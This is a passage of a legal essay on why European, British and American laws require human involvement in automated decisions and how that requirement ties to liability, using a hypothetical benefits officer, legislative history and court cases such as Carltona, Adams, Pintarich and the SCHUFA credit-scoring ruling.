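# Why the law requires human input in decisions that humans barely control, and how this is tied to liability

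## What the law requires of a human decision-maker, and four explanations for it

Many laws require that a person take part when an organisation uses a machine to make an important decision about someone. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has postponed the high-risk obligations. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind and found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee such systems effectively. Decades of research on automation give reasons to doubt this. The requirement has spread anyway, and scholars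 disagree about what it is for.

Suppose a city benefits office buys software that reads each application for housing support and recommends granting or refusing it. No recommendation takes effect until an officer presses a button. The officer sees a name, a coloured bar and two buttons, and she presses one of them about every eight seconds. She can overrule the software, but she then has to open the file, read it and type a reason, and her manager counts how many files she completes.

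One applicant is a school cook whose employer changed payroll companies in March. Both companies reported her wages for that month, so the software counts the same pay twice, which puts her income above the limit and turns the bar red. Her payslips are in the file, and anyone who spent five minutes on them would see the mistake, but the officer presses "refuse" and moves on to the next case. The cook gets a letter in the officer's name, falls behind with her rent and loses her flat before an appeal corrects the error. She goes to a lawyer, who has to work out who made the decision and who must compensate her.

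### Who decided

The officer gave human input when she pressed the button, because human input is any part a person plays in reaching a particular decision, whether or not it changes the result. It is much less clear whether she also exercised human oversight, which means watching a machine system while having the power to step in, override it or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful only where the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality. In one of its examples, which is close to the cook's situation, a welfare system should recognise when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared, alert a person and, where necessary, hand the case over.

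The officer instead rubber-stamped the machine's output, approving it without seriously examining it. Causes of rubber-stamping include haste and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This helps the cook's lawyer because the strictest rules apply to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are "solely" automated, meaning that no human plays a meaningful part. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on applying the GDPR, gives "solely" the same meaning. The lawyer can therefore argue that no human made the decision, even though the officer approved it.

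Under the AI Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The benefits office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The officer is a reviewer, the person who checks or approves an output before or after it takes effect.

Engineers and lawyers often describe a reviewer as "in the loop" or "on the loop" without agreeing on what the loop is. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test based on whether the system would still produce decisions without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If it would, but the person could have blocked or changed a result, the person is on the loop. The benefits officer is in the loop because no decision goes out without her. If the provider changed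 one setting so that each refusal went out after eight seconds unless she objected, she would be on the loop. Her screen and her working day would look much the same, but refusals would go out even while she was away from her desk.

She can be a gate without being an overseer. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for someone who is prepared to monitor a system and well enough placed to intervene that the risks fall substantially. An officer who has to approve every file but reads none of them is necessary to every decision and oversees nothing. A colleague who watches the refusal rate, notices the jump in March and holds back the letters has handled no individual file, but has done more for the cook. One person can hold both roles, but the combination is awkward because someone whose action the process needs is part of it and may lose the distance that checking requires.

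Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 GDPR as naturally calling for a gate, and Article 14 of the AI Act, which demands effective oversight, as calling for a switch that works. The two differ less in practice than in wording, because a regulator who reads "solely" in Article 22 to mean "without a meaningful human part" will not accept a token gate either. Usage of "human in the loop" also varies. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies the phrase to anyone involved in a particular decision, and deliberately includes people who cannot do the job, because the law regularly puts such people in that role.

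### Who pays

Fault liability is liability for carelessness. Its main form in English law is negligence. A person is liable in negligence if they owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Whittaker sets out this test in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* while summarising a July 2026 statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts.

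Under strict liability, a person can owe compensation without having been careless. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 can impose this liability on the producer of a defective product, although Whittaker notes that the Act probably does not cover pure software.

Vicarious liability is liability for what someone else did, typically an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. The employer need not be at fault.

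Vicarious liability gives the officer's click an importance that has nothing to do with accuracy. Software is not a legal person. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in its account of the taskforce's work, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. If the officer was careless, the cook's lawyer has an employee's wrong to lay at the employer's door. Without the officer that route closes, and the lawyer must show that the office itself was careless, perhaps in buying the software without testing it, or else find a strict rule or a duty that the office cannot delegate. (The taskforce left public authorities' use of AI out of its statement, so a real claim against a city would raise further questions. The reasoning fits a private insurer with the same screen.)

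Whether the officer was careless depends on what she could have done, because fault normally presupposes some control. Carelessness means doing less than a reasonable person would have done in the same position, and a reasonable person can't do the impossible. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a human might legitimately bear responsibility if he or she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The officer had formal authority to grant the benefit, and perhaps the judgment, but she did not have five minutes to open the file that contained the information. A court that blamed her anyway would make her what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for the failure of a system over which he or she had little control.

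Strict liability avoids the problem of control, since the claimant does not have to prove that the payer could have prevented the harm by taking more care. Vicarious liability avoids it only for the employer, because someone must still have committed the wrong. Where that wrong is an officer's negligence, a court still has to ask whether the officer could have prevented the harm.

### Four reasons for requiring the officer

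If officers like this one barely control the outcome, it is odd that lawmakers keep requiring them. After studying EU policy documents on AI, Riikka Koulu asked, roughly, why we still treat human input as fundamental, given the limits of human control and its ties to liability (*Human Control over Automation*, 2020). Her tentative answer was that human agency serves to justify legal decisions. Three other main explanations compete with hers.

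The most familiar explanation is correction. People are there to catch the machine's mistakes, notice circumstances it was not built for and take over when it breaks down. If this is the reason, the law should drop the requirement where reviewers do not improve results, or replace it with something that does, such as regular audits. It should also set strict standards for reviewers' working conditions. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends oversight in proportion to the risk, with training, documentation and technical safeguards, which is roughly what a rule aimed at correction would require.

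Some evidence suggests that a reviewer can help. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and begin seizing their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when a human reviewed the case. The comparison is rough, because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. The error rate was also still high with human review. After a class action, the state nonetheless promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

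A correct decision may still be unjustified as an exercise of legal authority, because nobody gave reasons for it or because it treated the applicant only as data. If lawmakers require a human to ensure that decisions are justified, the requirement should apply even where the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. It should be strictest where officials exercise power over someone's rights; Koulu contrasts software that arranges search results with software that decides on refugee status. It should also rule out rubber-stamping, since an officer who never considered the cook's case has no reasons of her own to give and could only invent an explanation afterwards.

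On the liability explanation, the law requires a human so that someone can answer for the harm. If this is right, the rules should identify a responsible person and preserve a record of who signed, but do little to check whether the signature ever changes anything. The requirement should also be weaker wherever a statute already makes the provider or deployer pay without proof of fault. But companies and cities are legal persons with more money than a benefits officer, and the cook can sue them directly, so a supporter of this view has to say what the officer adds. One answer is that an employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has done wrong, and the officer is that employee. Another is that she draws blame away from everyone who designed, bought and configured the system, in which case nobody has much reason to give her the time to do the job properly.

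Finally, the officer may be there because her presence makes automation politically acceptable. Crootof and colleagues describe a "stand-in" role, in which the human is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks, and they suspect that many humans in the loop now play it. Nicolas Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, and calls the logic "politically reassuring". Green objects that oversight policies legitimize faulty systems without fixing them. If this explanation is right, we would expect the law to be vague about what the human has to do, nobody to measure whether the review works, and the requirement to persist however much evidence shows that reviewers perform poorly.

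Vague drafting is weak evidence of cynicism, though. A legislator who believed that human reviewers would correct errors, and never thought to check whether they do, would write much the same law.

Crootof and colleagues list further roles for humans, such as slowing a system down, preserving jobs and helping people use the software. These may well explain particular rules, but they seem too narrow to explain a requirement that appears in so many fields.

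### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations differ most clearly when human review fails to reduce errors. Suppose a careful trial shows that a benefits office makes as many wrong refusals with its officers as without them. A lawmaker who wanted correction would redesign the officers' job or abolish it. One who wanted justification would give the officers time to consider each case and write reasons, even if the error rate stayed the same. One who wanted somebody to hold liable could keep the officers in their current role, or could dismiss them and make the office pay for every wrongful refusal. One who wanted reassurance would change nothing, and would want the trial's result not to become widely known.

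Experiments and records from systems in use can show whether reviewers correct errors, but they cannot by themselves show why the law requires reviewers, because people often pass laws for reasons that turn out to be mistaken. Evidence that reviewers fail to correct errors bears on lawmakers' motives only after lawmakers have learned of it and had a chance to respond.

Legislative records are closer to direct evidence of motive, but politicians give the reasons that sound best, such as preventing errors and protecting dignity. Few will say on the record that they want someone to blame or that the human is there for show, so the absence of such statements is weak evidence against those explanations. Court rulings help because a judge has to say what human involvement would have been enough. If a name on the letter is enough, that weakens the correction and justification explanations. But if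 the judge asks how long the officer spent on the file and whether she could have refused to follow the recommendation, that supports them and weakens the idea that the human is there for show.

The liability explanation is the easiest to test clearly, because legislatures have sometimes decided in advance who pays. Where they have done so and still require a human, liability cannot be the whole reason. Lawsuits, unlike statutes, can show whether the human who was present actually bore the cost. Political acceptability can be tested with surveys and mock-jury experiments, which can show whether a human's presence makes people more willing to accept a decision, and whether it still does once they know that she spent eight seconds on it. Philosophical argument can show whether a legal decision needs a human author, but not whether any legislator required one for that reason.

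More than one explanation may hold for the same rule. Crootof and colleagues point out that one human often fills several roles at once, and Michigan's promise to involve a person in every fraud case could have served all four purposes. A single statute or settlement will seldom be enough to tell which explanations apply. Cases in which only some of the purposes would justify requiring a human are more informative, such as when a machine makes fewer errors than its reviewers, or when a company has already agreed to pay for whatever goes wrong.

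## What lawmakers said when they required human involvement

In January 1978 France passed a data protection law in response to the outcry over SAFARI, a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number, which *Le Monde* had exposed four years earlier. Article 2 of the law covered decisions that involve a judgment about someone's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person. Officials and private companies could use a profile, provided it was not the only basis for their decision.

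Only the rule for officials spread. Read literally, it lets an office rely on a profile as long as someone adds something to it, however little. The rule for courts did not allow this, because a judge signs every judgment anyway. French legislators therefore knew how to write a restriction that a signature would not satisfy, but they applied it only to courts.

### The 1995 directive

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a similar rule for all member states in a draft data protection directive. The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them, and that they lose their influence when a powerful institution decides on the basis of their "data shadow" alone. This reason has little to do with mistakes and is close to the justification explanation, since a refusal wrongs an applicant whom nobody heard even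 if it is accurate.

When the Commission revised the draft in October 1992, it also warned that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibilities. The Commission was describing automation bias a few years before the term became common. It said software could assist a decision, but "human judgment must have its place". For example, an employer should not reject a job-seeker solely because of a score on a computerised psychological test.

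So the officials who drafted the European rule expected people to defer to machines. Their warning does not clearly support any one of the four explanations, because an official who abdicates responsibility stops catching errors and can no longer answer for the result. The Commission did not separate these two problems, and the passage does not mention compensation.

Article 15 of the directive, as adopted in 1995, gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects that was based "solely" on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Under the contract exception, a company that granted a person's request needed no further safeguard, but one that refused had to protect the person's interests, for instance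 by letting them put their point of view. The drafters were evidently more worried about automated refusals than about automated decisions in general.

In *Minding the Machine* (2001), an early close reading of Article 15, Lee Bygrave traced the provision back to the French law. Article 15 was narrow in scope. The 1992 memorandum excluded a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the customer has exceeded a credit limit, since the machine has not profiled anyone. The school cook whose wages the software counted twice might also have fallen outside the article, because the decision to refuse her was based on a sum and a threshold rather than a profile.

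### Why Europe and the United States diverged

American lawmakers of the same period had similar computers but did not create a comparable right. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop*, Meg Leta Jones (2017) compared how privacy law was made in Europe and the United States and found different ideas of what automation does. Europeans treated automated processing as a threat to the dignity of the person it concerned, which led to a right to a human. Americans associated computers with fairness and objectivity, so their law encouraged full automation.

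Credit regulation is an example of the American view. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, as long as the system does not count old age against anyone. A loan officer who relies on personal judgment has less freedom to consider age. The rules reflect more trust in the formula than in human judgment, which is roughly the reverse of Article 15.

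If Jones is right, the European rule did not come from measurements of how well machines performed, since they were no more error-prone in Europe than in the United States. Her account fits the rule's origins better than its later spread, because a cultural difference from the 1970s can't explain why the United States has adopted similar requirements. Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects, and human review has since become common in American rules for government AI.

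### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 also covers solely automated decisions in which the software doesn't evaluate someone's personality or conduct, so the cook's sum and threshold now count. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, although it is worded as a "right not to be subject" to such decisions.

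An organisation may still fully automate a decision in three situations: when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but the article lets the legislature choose them.

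Article 22's general rule therefore requires a person to take a real part before the decision is made, while its exceptions let a machine decide and give anyone who asks access to a person afterwards. A reviewer who hears complaints has a better chance of spotting a mistake than an officer pressing a button every eight seconds, because the reviewer sees only disputed cases, usually with new information. But this review does not help applicants who do not know that they can complain, or who have already lost the flat.

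Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, gives several reasons for restricting automation. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They guide interpretation but are not binding on their own.) The recital mentions correcting inaccuracies, reducing the risk of error and preventing discrimination, as well as the chance to be heard and to receive an explanation. Supporters of either the correction or the justification explanation can therefore cite it.

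In March 2014 the European Parliament voted to restrict significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and to require a human assessment with an explanation. That wording would clearly have covered the benefits officer, whose only part in refusing the cook was one click. The final text dropped "or predominantly". Legislators did not adopt a rule aimed at the deference that the Commission had described in 1992, and left regulators and courts to decide how much human input is enough.

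### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act covers the human's role in much more detail. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, and must either build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

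The article then lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The overseer should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and interpret the output correctly. He or she should also be able to ignore or reverse an output, decline to use the system, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The overseer should also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

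This last provision requires only that the provider supply the system in a way that lets the officer stay aware of her tendency to follow the machine's recommendations. It does not require her to resist them. Awareness may not remove the bias, and it gives her no extra time to open the file. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act concentrates on providers and so does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. They also doubt that an awareness requirement would be easy to enforce.

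Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The office must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it finds a serious risk. These duties come closer to addressing the officer's real difficulties, although the article sets no limit on the number of cases an officer handles per hour.

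Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone may act on it. The recital cites the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason. The double check is not required in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, and these include some of the areas where a wrong match would do the most harm.

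The EU AI Act mainly presents human oversight as a way to correct errors. Article 14 says that oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said that testing, risk management and human oversight would reduce erroneous or biased decisions in areas such as education, employment and policing. The recitals also mention dignity. EU lawmakers were open about wanting public acceptance too, since Article 1 says that one purpose of the regulation is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. They could want this without meaning to mislead anyone, because a safeguard that worked would also earn trust.

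### Keeping the rule under pressure

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two bills to simplify EU digital law, one of which, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's new wording for Article 22, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies.

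Changing "not unless" to "only where" makes little logical difference, but it could affect doubtful cases. It replaces the individual's right with a conditional permission for the organisation, so a court might start from a different presumption. The more practical change concerned contracts. Regulators have held that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method, often a human decision, would work as well. The Commission's text would allow the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". A lender could then argue that it needs automated refusals even though its staff could decide the same applications. According to a note by the Council of the EU, the Commission said that the proposal was not intended to weaken protections.

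Member states resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council's first compromise appeared to remove the changes to the article's structure, and welcomed this. In April the Council presidency, which drafts compromises between the governments, explained its next version in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). At the demand of several delegations, the text kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and its character as a right. But the presidency conceded much of the contract point by adding a recital saying that automation can be necessary even where it is not the only way to take the decision. The revised draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again states the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and retains the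 right to human intervention.

The April note is a working paper with restricted distribution, so it was written with less need to impress the public. Its stated reason for the compromise is still that it "maintains key principles" while making the contract exception easier to apply. Its passage on Article 22 doesn't claim that human reviewers catch errors or refer to research on whether they do. The governments were defending a principle they already had, which fits justification better than correction, but also fits reluctance to be seen removing a right.

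EU ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier compromise. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, changes the cookie rules and allows some use of sensitive data in training AI models. White does not mention Article 22. The May draft shows which way the governments were leaning, but the wording could have changed in the next five months.

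The mandate is only one side's opening position. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own, which it had not done as of 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The draft report that two parliamentary committees negotiated in June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). But in early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart on the bill as a whole.

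The Commission's other bill, on the AI Act, moved faster, and the Council gave it final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The bill keeps human oversight in the Act but delays the high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and national authorities that were not ready.

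The delay is poor evidence that lawmakers doubted human oversight, because it also covers the other high-risk duties. But it does show that they preferred having no enforceable oversight duty for another sixteen months to having one that companies did not yet know how to meet. If the city's software counts as AI, the Act will not require the officer in cases like the cook's to be competent until the end of 2027.

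### The British alternative

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and its government considered abolishing the rule. In 2021 a taskforce on regulatory reform recommended removing it, arguing that it made automating routine processes burdensome and costly. Most respondents to the government's consultation on the idea objected. The government then said it would recast Article 22 as a right to specific safeguards instead of a general prohibition.

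The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation take most significant decisions by machine alone, without having to fit them into one of the old exceptions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old kind of restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. Under the Act, the benefits office could probably drop its officer for straightforward income checks and keep a smaller team for complaints.

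The same Act is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because it puts the test of human involvement into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so an employer can't escape the safeguards by adding a person who does nothing. Anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

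The British government questioned the requirement for human involvement, published its reasons and loosened it, which complicates the idea that the requirement survives only because nobody dares to question it. Although the government regarded the rule as a burden, it kept human review for anyone who asks. A lawmaker who cared about people's ability to contest decisions, or who wanted errors corrected cheaply, might choose roughly this arrangement. It is an odd choice for a lawmaker who mainly wanted a named individual to blame, because most decisions will now have no such individual.

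### What the policy documents take for granted

Koulu examined three EU policy documents on AI using post-structural policy analysis. This method assumes that policy-makers partly create the problems they say they are solving. The researcher therefore works backwards from the proposed solution to the problem it presupposes, then asks what the document leaves out. To establish what human control can realistically do, Koulu first reviewed research on how people and machines work together. She then compared the findings with the promises in the documents.

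The documents' stated aim was to put people at the centre of AI development. Koulu found an underlying fear of losing control, which the documents framed as an ethical concern, with human autonomy as a last line of defence. She also found that they did not reflect the research on the weaknesses of human control and that they treated humans and machines as rivals. They promised control but contained little about the people who would exercise it.

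The 2019 ethics guidelines by the Commission's expert group on AI, one of the texts behind this policy, conceded that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. They also advised more testing and stricter governance for systems that people are less able to oversee. The Act that followed requires both testing and human oversight, although a reader could take the guidelines' advice as an argument for dropping the human where testing is good enough.

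Koulu also warned that once lawmakers turn a political aim into a legal concept, that concept defines rights and duties, and it becomes difficult to challenge at a fundamental level whether it works. Lawyers will argue about whether a particular officer's involvement was meaningful, and stop asking whether officers should be involved at all. She published this in April 2020, when human oversight still appeared mainly in guidelines. A year later the Commission proposed Article 14. The debate over the Digital Omnibus partly supports her, since the governments argued about the form and exceptions of Article 22 but did not debate the value of human review. Britain is only a partial counterexample, because a fundamental challenge did arise there but ended in a compromise.

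Ben Green's survey of 41 oversight policies supports Koulu's complaint about evidence and uses a much larger sample. Some of these policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials remain free to overrule the software. The more demanding ones require meaningful input, for instance from people who understand the system. Green objects to all of them because nobody checked whether people can do the job, and he adds that blame for flawed software shifts towards front-line staff.

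He would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Lawmakers who required human involvement mainly to correct errors would have no obvious reason to refuse this, apart from cost and delay. European and British legislators have not adopted anything like it for ordinary government software, which is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that correcting errors isn't their main reason. Legislatures rarely demand trial evidence for any procedural safeguard, and few have asked for proof that appeals or public hearings reduce errors.

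### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Drafting records are biased toward reasons that other governments can accept, because a government that wants a compromise will offer those. Delegations can also agree on a word like "meaningful" while hoping for different things from it, and nobody has to reconcile their reasons afterwards. In Article 22, one delegation may have wanted fewer mistakes, another a right to be heard, and a third only to conclude the negotiations, and the text would be the same.

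The records are even harder to interpret because later lawmakers inherited the rule. French legislators chose it in 1978, after a scandal. The drafters of 1995 borrowed it, those of 2016 widened it, and the governments of 2026 mostly declined to weaken it. Keeping a rule takes less conviction than creating one, so the April note is good evidence that governments did not want to give up the prohibition, but little evidence of what they believed the human would do.

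The choices drafters made when they had a stronger option are better evidence than their statements. France kept the strict rule for its courts and gave officials a looser one. The EU dropped the word "predominantly", and later asked providers to make automation bias noticeable but did not limit caseloads. The main exception is the double check for biometric matches, which itself has an exception. This pattern suggests that lawmakers were not willing to pay whatever correction would cost. Properly reviewing every file would cancel much of the saving that led the office to buy the software, so even legislators who sincerely wanted fewer errors could have objected to the expense.

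Lawmakers rarely mentioned liability in these records. The Commission wrote about responsibility in 1992, but it meant an official's duty to think, and the EU has dealt with compensation in separate laws such as the 2024 Product Liability Directive. Koulu notes that scholars do give liability as a reason for keeping humans in control, because existing liability regimes require human actors who can be held responsible. Lawmakers may have left liability out because it was not one of their reasons, or because they took it for granted, since until recently a human official was involved in every official decision.

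## Court rulings on when a human has really decided

Courts had to work out who had made an official decision long before software was involved. In 1943 the English Court of Appeal heard a complaint from Carltona, a company whose factory the wartime government had requisitioned. The Commissioners of Works held the power to requisition, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had used it, and the company argued that a commissioner should have considered the matter personally. The court disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned, in a passage that Lord Kerr quotes in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one and could not be expected to think about each of thousands of requisitions.

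Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision counts as the minister's own. Lord Greene tied this to the minister's duty to answer to Parliament, both for what officials do and for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it. English law has therefore long treated ministers as having made decisions in cases they may never have heard of. This gives some support to the liability explanation in a broad, political form, because the law made the minister answerable for the result without requiring the minister to check anything. But in Carltona a competent official did consider the factory, so the court only had to decide whether one person's decision could count as another's, and had no reason to ask whether a human had to decide at all.

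The principle has limits. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried twice to escape, and was convicted and imprisoned for it. Decades later he argued that the detention had been unlawful, because the law allowed it only where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism, and the Secretary of State had apparently never considered his case. The UK Supreme Court agreed and quashed his convictions. It held that the legislation treated making an order and signing it as separate acts, and let junior ministers do only the signing. Lord Kerr also relied on the seriousness of detaining someone without trial, possibly for ever, and on the light workload, since a later Secretary of State had considered every order himself.

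So a signature was not enough when liberty was at stake and personal attention was feasible. Many people in government thought the court had misunderstood how ministries work. In 2023, Parliament passed provisions that aimed to reverse the ruling retrospectively, according to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*.

Judges may also look for a person for historical reasons. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, Sales (2025) explains that English public law developed without treating the state as a legal actor, and that courts instead controlled individual officials. If that is right, the legal emphasis on human deciders comes partly from old remedies, which none of the four explanations covers.

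### A letter that nobody meant to write

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the question of whether a decision needs a mind. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax and interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest, roughly A$335,000. An authorised officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with him and his accountant, then typed some details into a template system. The system generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, with a sentence stating that this included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how that sentence had got there. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled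 only part of it.

All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them held that no decision had been made about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their test as requiring both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had not considered cancelling the interest, because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen often. They added that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter.

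Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions generally involve a mental process, but the majority had taken this description from a case about a different problem, which was when a tribunal that had certainly made up its mind could no longer change it. People sometimes decide things without thinking about them, as when a council grants one of two competing applications and so refuses the other. They also make decisions they did not intend. A court order binds even if the judge wrote it down wrongly, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips.

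Kerr would have asked instead whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, on a request assigned to him that he had authority to grant. Kerr thought this was no different from an official dictating a letter, the typist getting it wrong and the official signing it unread. A dog catcher who sent out a tax demand would not have made a decision, because the demand would not even appear to be authorised. If a mismatch between what an officer had in mind and what the agency's letter said meant there was no decision, the agency could disown any letter it regretted, and the people who had relied on it, here including a bank, would bear the loss.

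Kerr also thought the majority's test was becoming outdated. Australian agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and at least one statute expressly let a computer program decide. He therefore doubted cases like this would stay rare, and wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

By requiring human thought, the majority protected the agency from its own software. The ruling can be seen as a correction, since nobody had meant to give up about A$318,000, but Pintarich paid for the mistake rather than the office that made it. The dissent is closer to Carltona because it attributes the letter to the office that sent it, whatever any individual was thinking. I find it hard to see how the majority's test could survive in an agency that automates most of its letters, unless a statute deems the computer's output to be the agency's decision.

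### When a score is already the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), hers was the first case in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR.

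In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused to lend to consumers whose scores were too low.

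The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the information OQ needed, and the bank would have to explain information it didn't have. The ruling puts the duty on SCHUFA. SCHUFA may still score people by machine if an exception to Article 22 applies and it provides the safeguards that exception requires.

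The CJEU looked at the influence of the score, not at what the bank's employees did with it, how long they took or whether they could ignore it. Having a human at the end of the process therefore did not exempt the earlier automated step from the rules on automated decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law only requires a person to sign. Under the causal test that Baum and Laux propose, by contrast, an employee whose approval the bank requires is in the loop, however routine the approval.

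In another case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

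### Uber's symbolic reviewers

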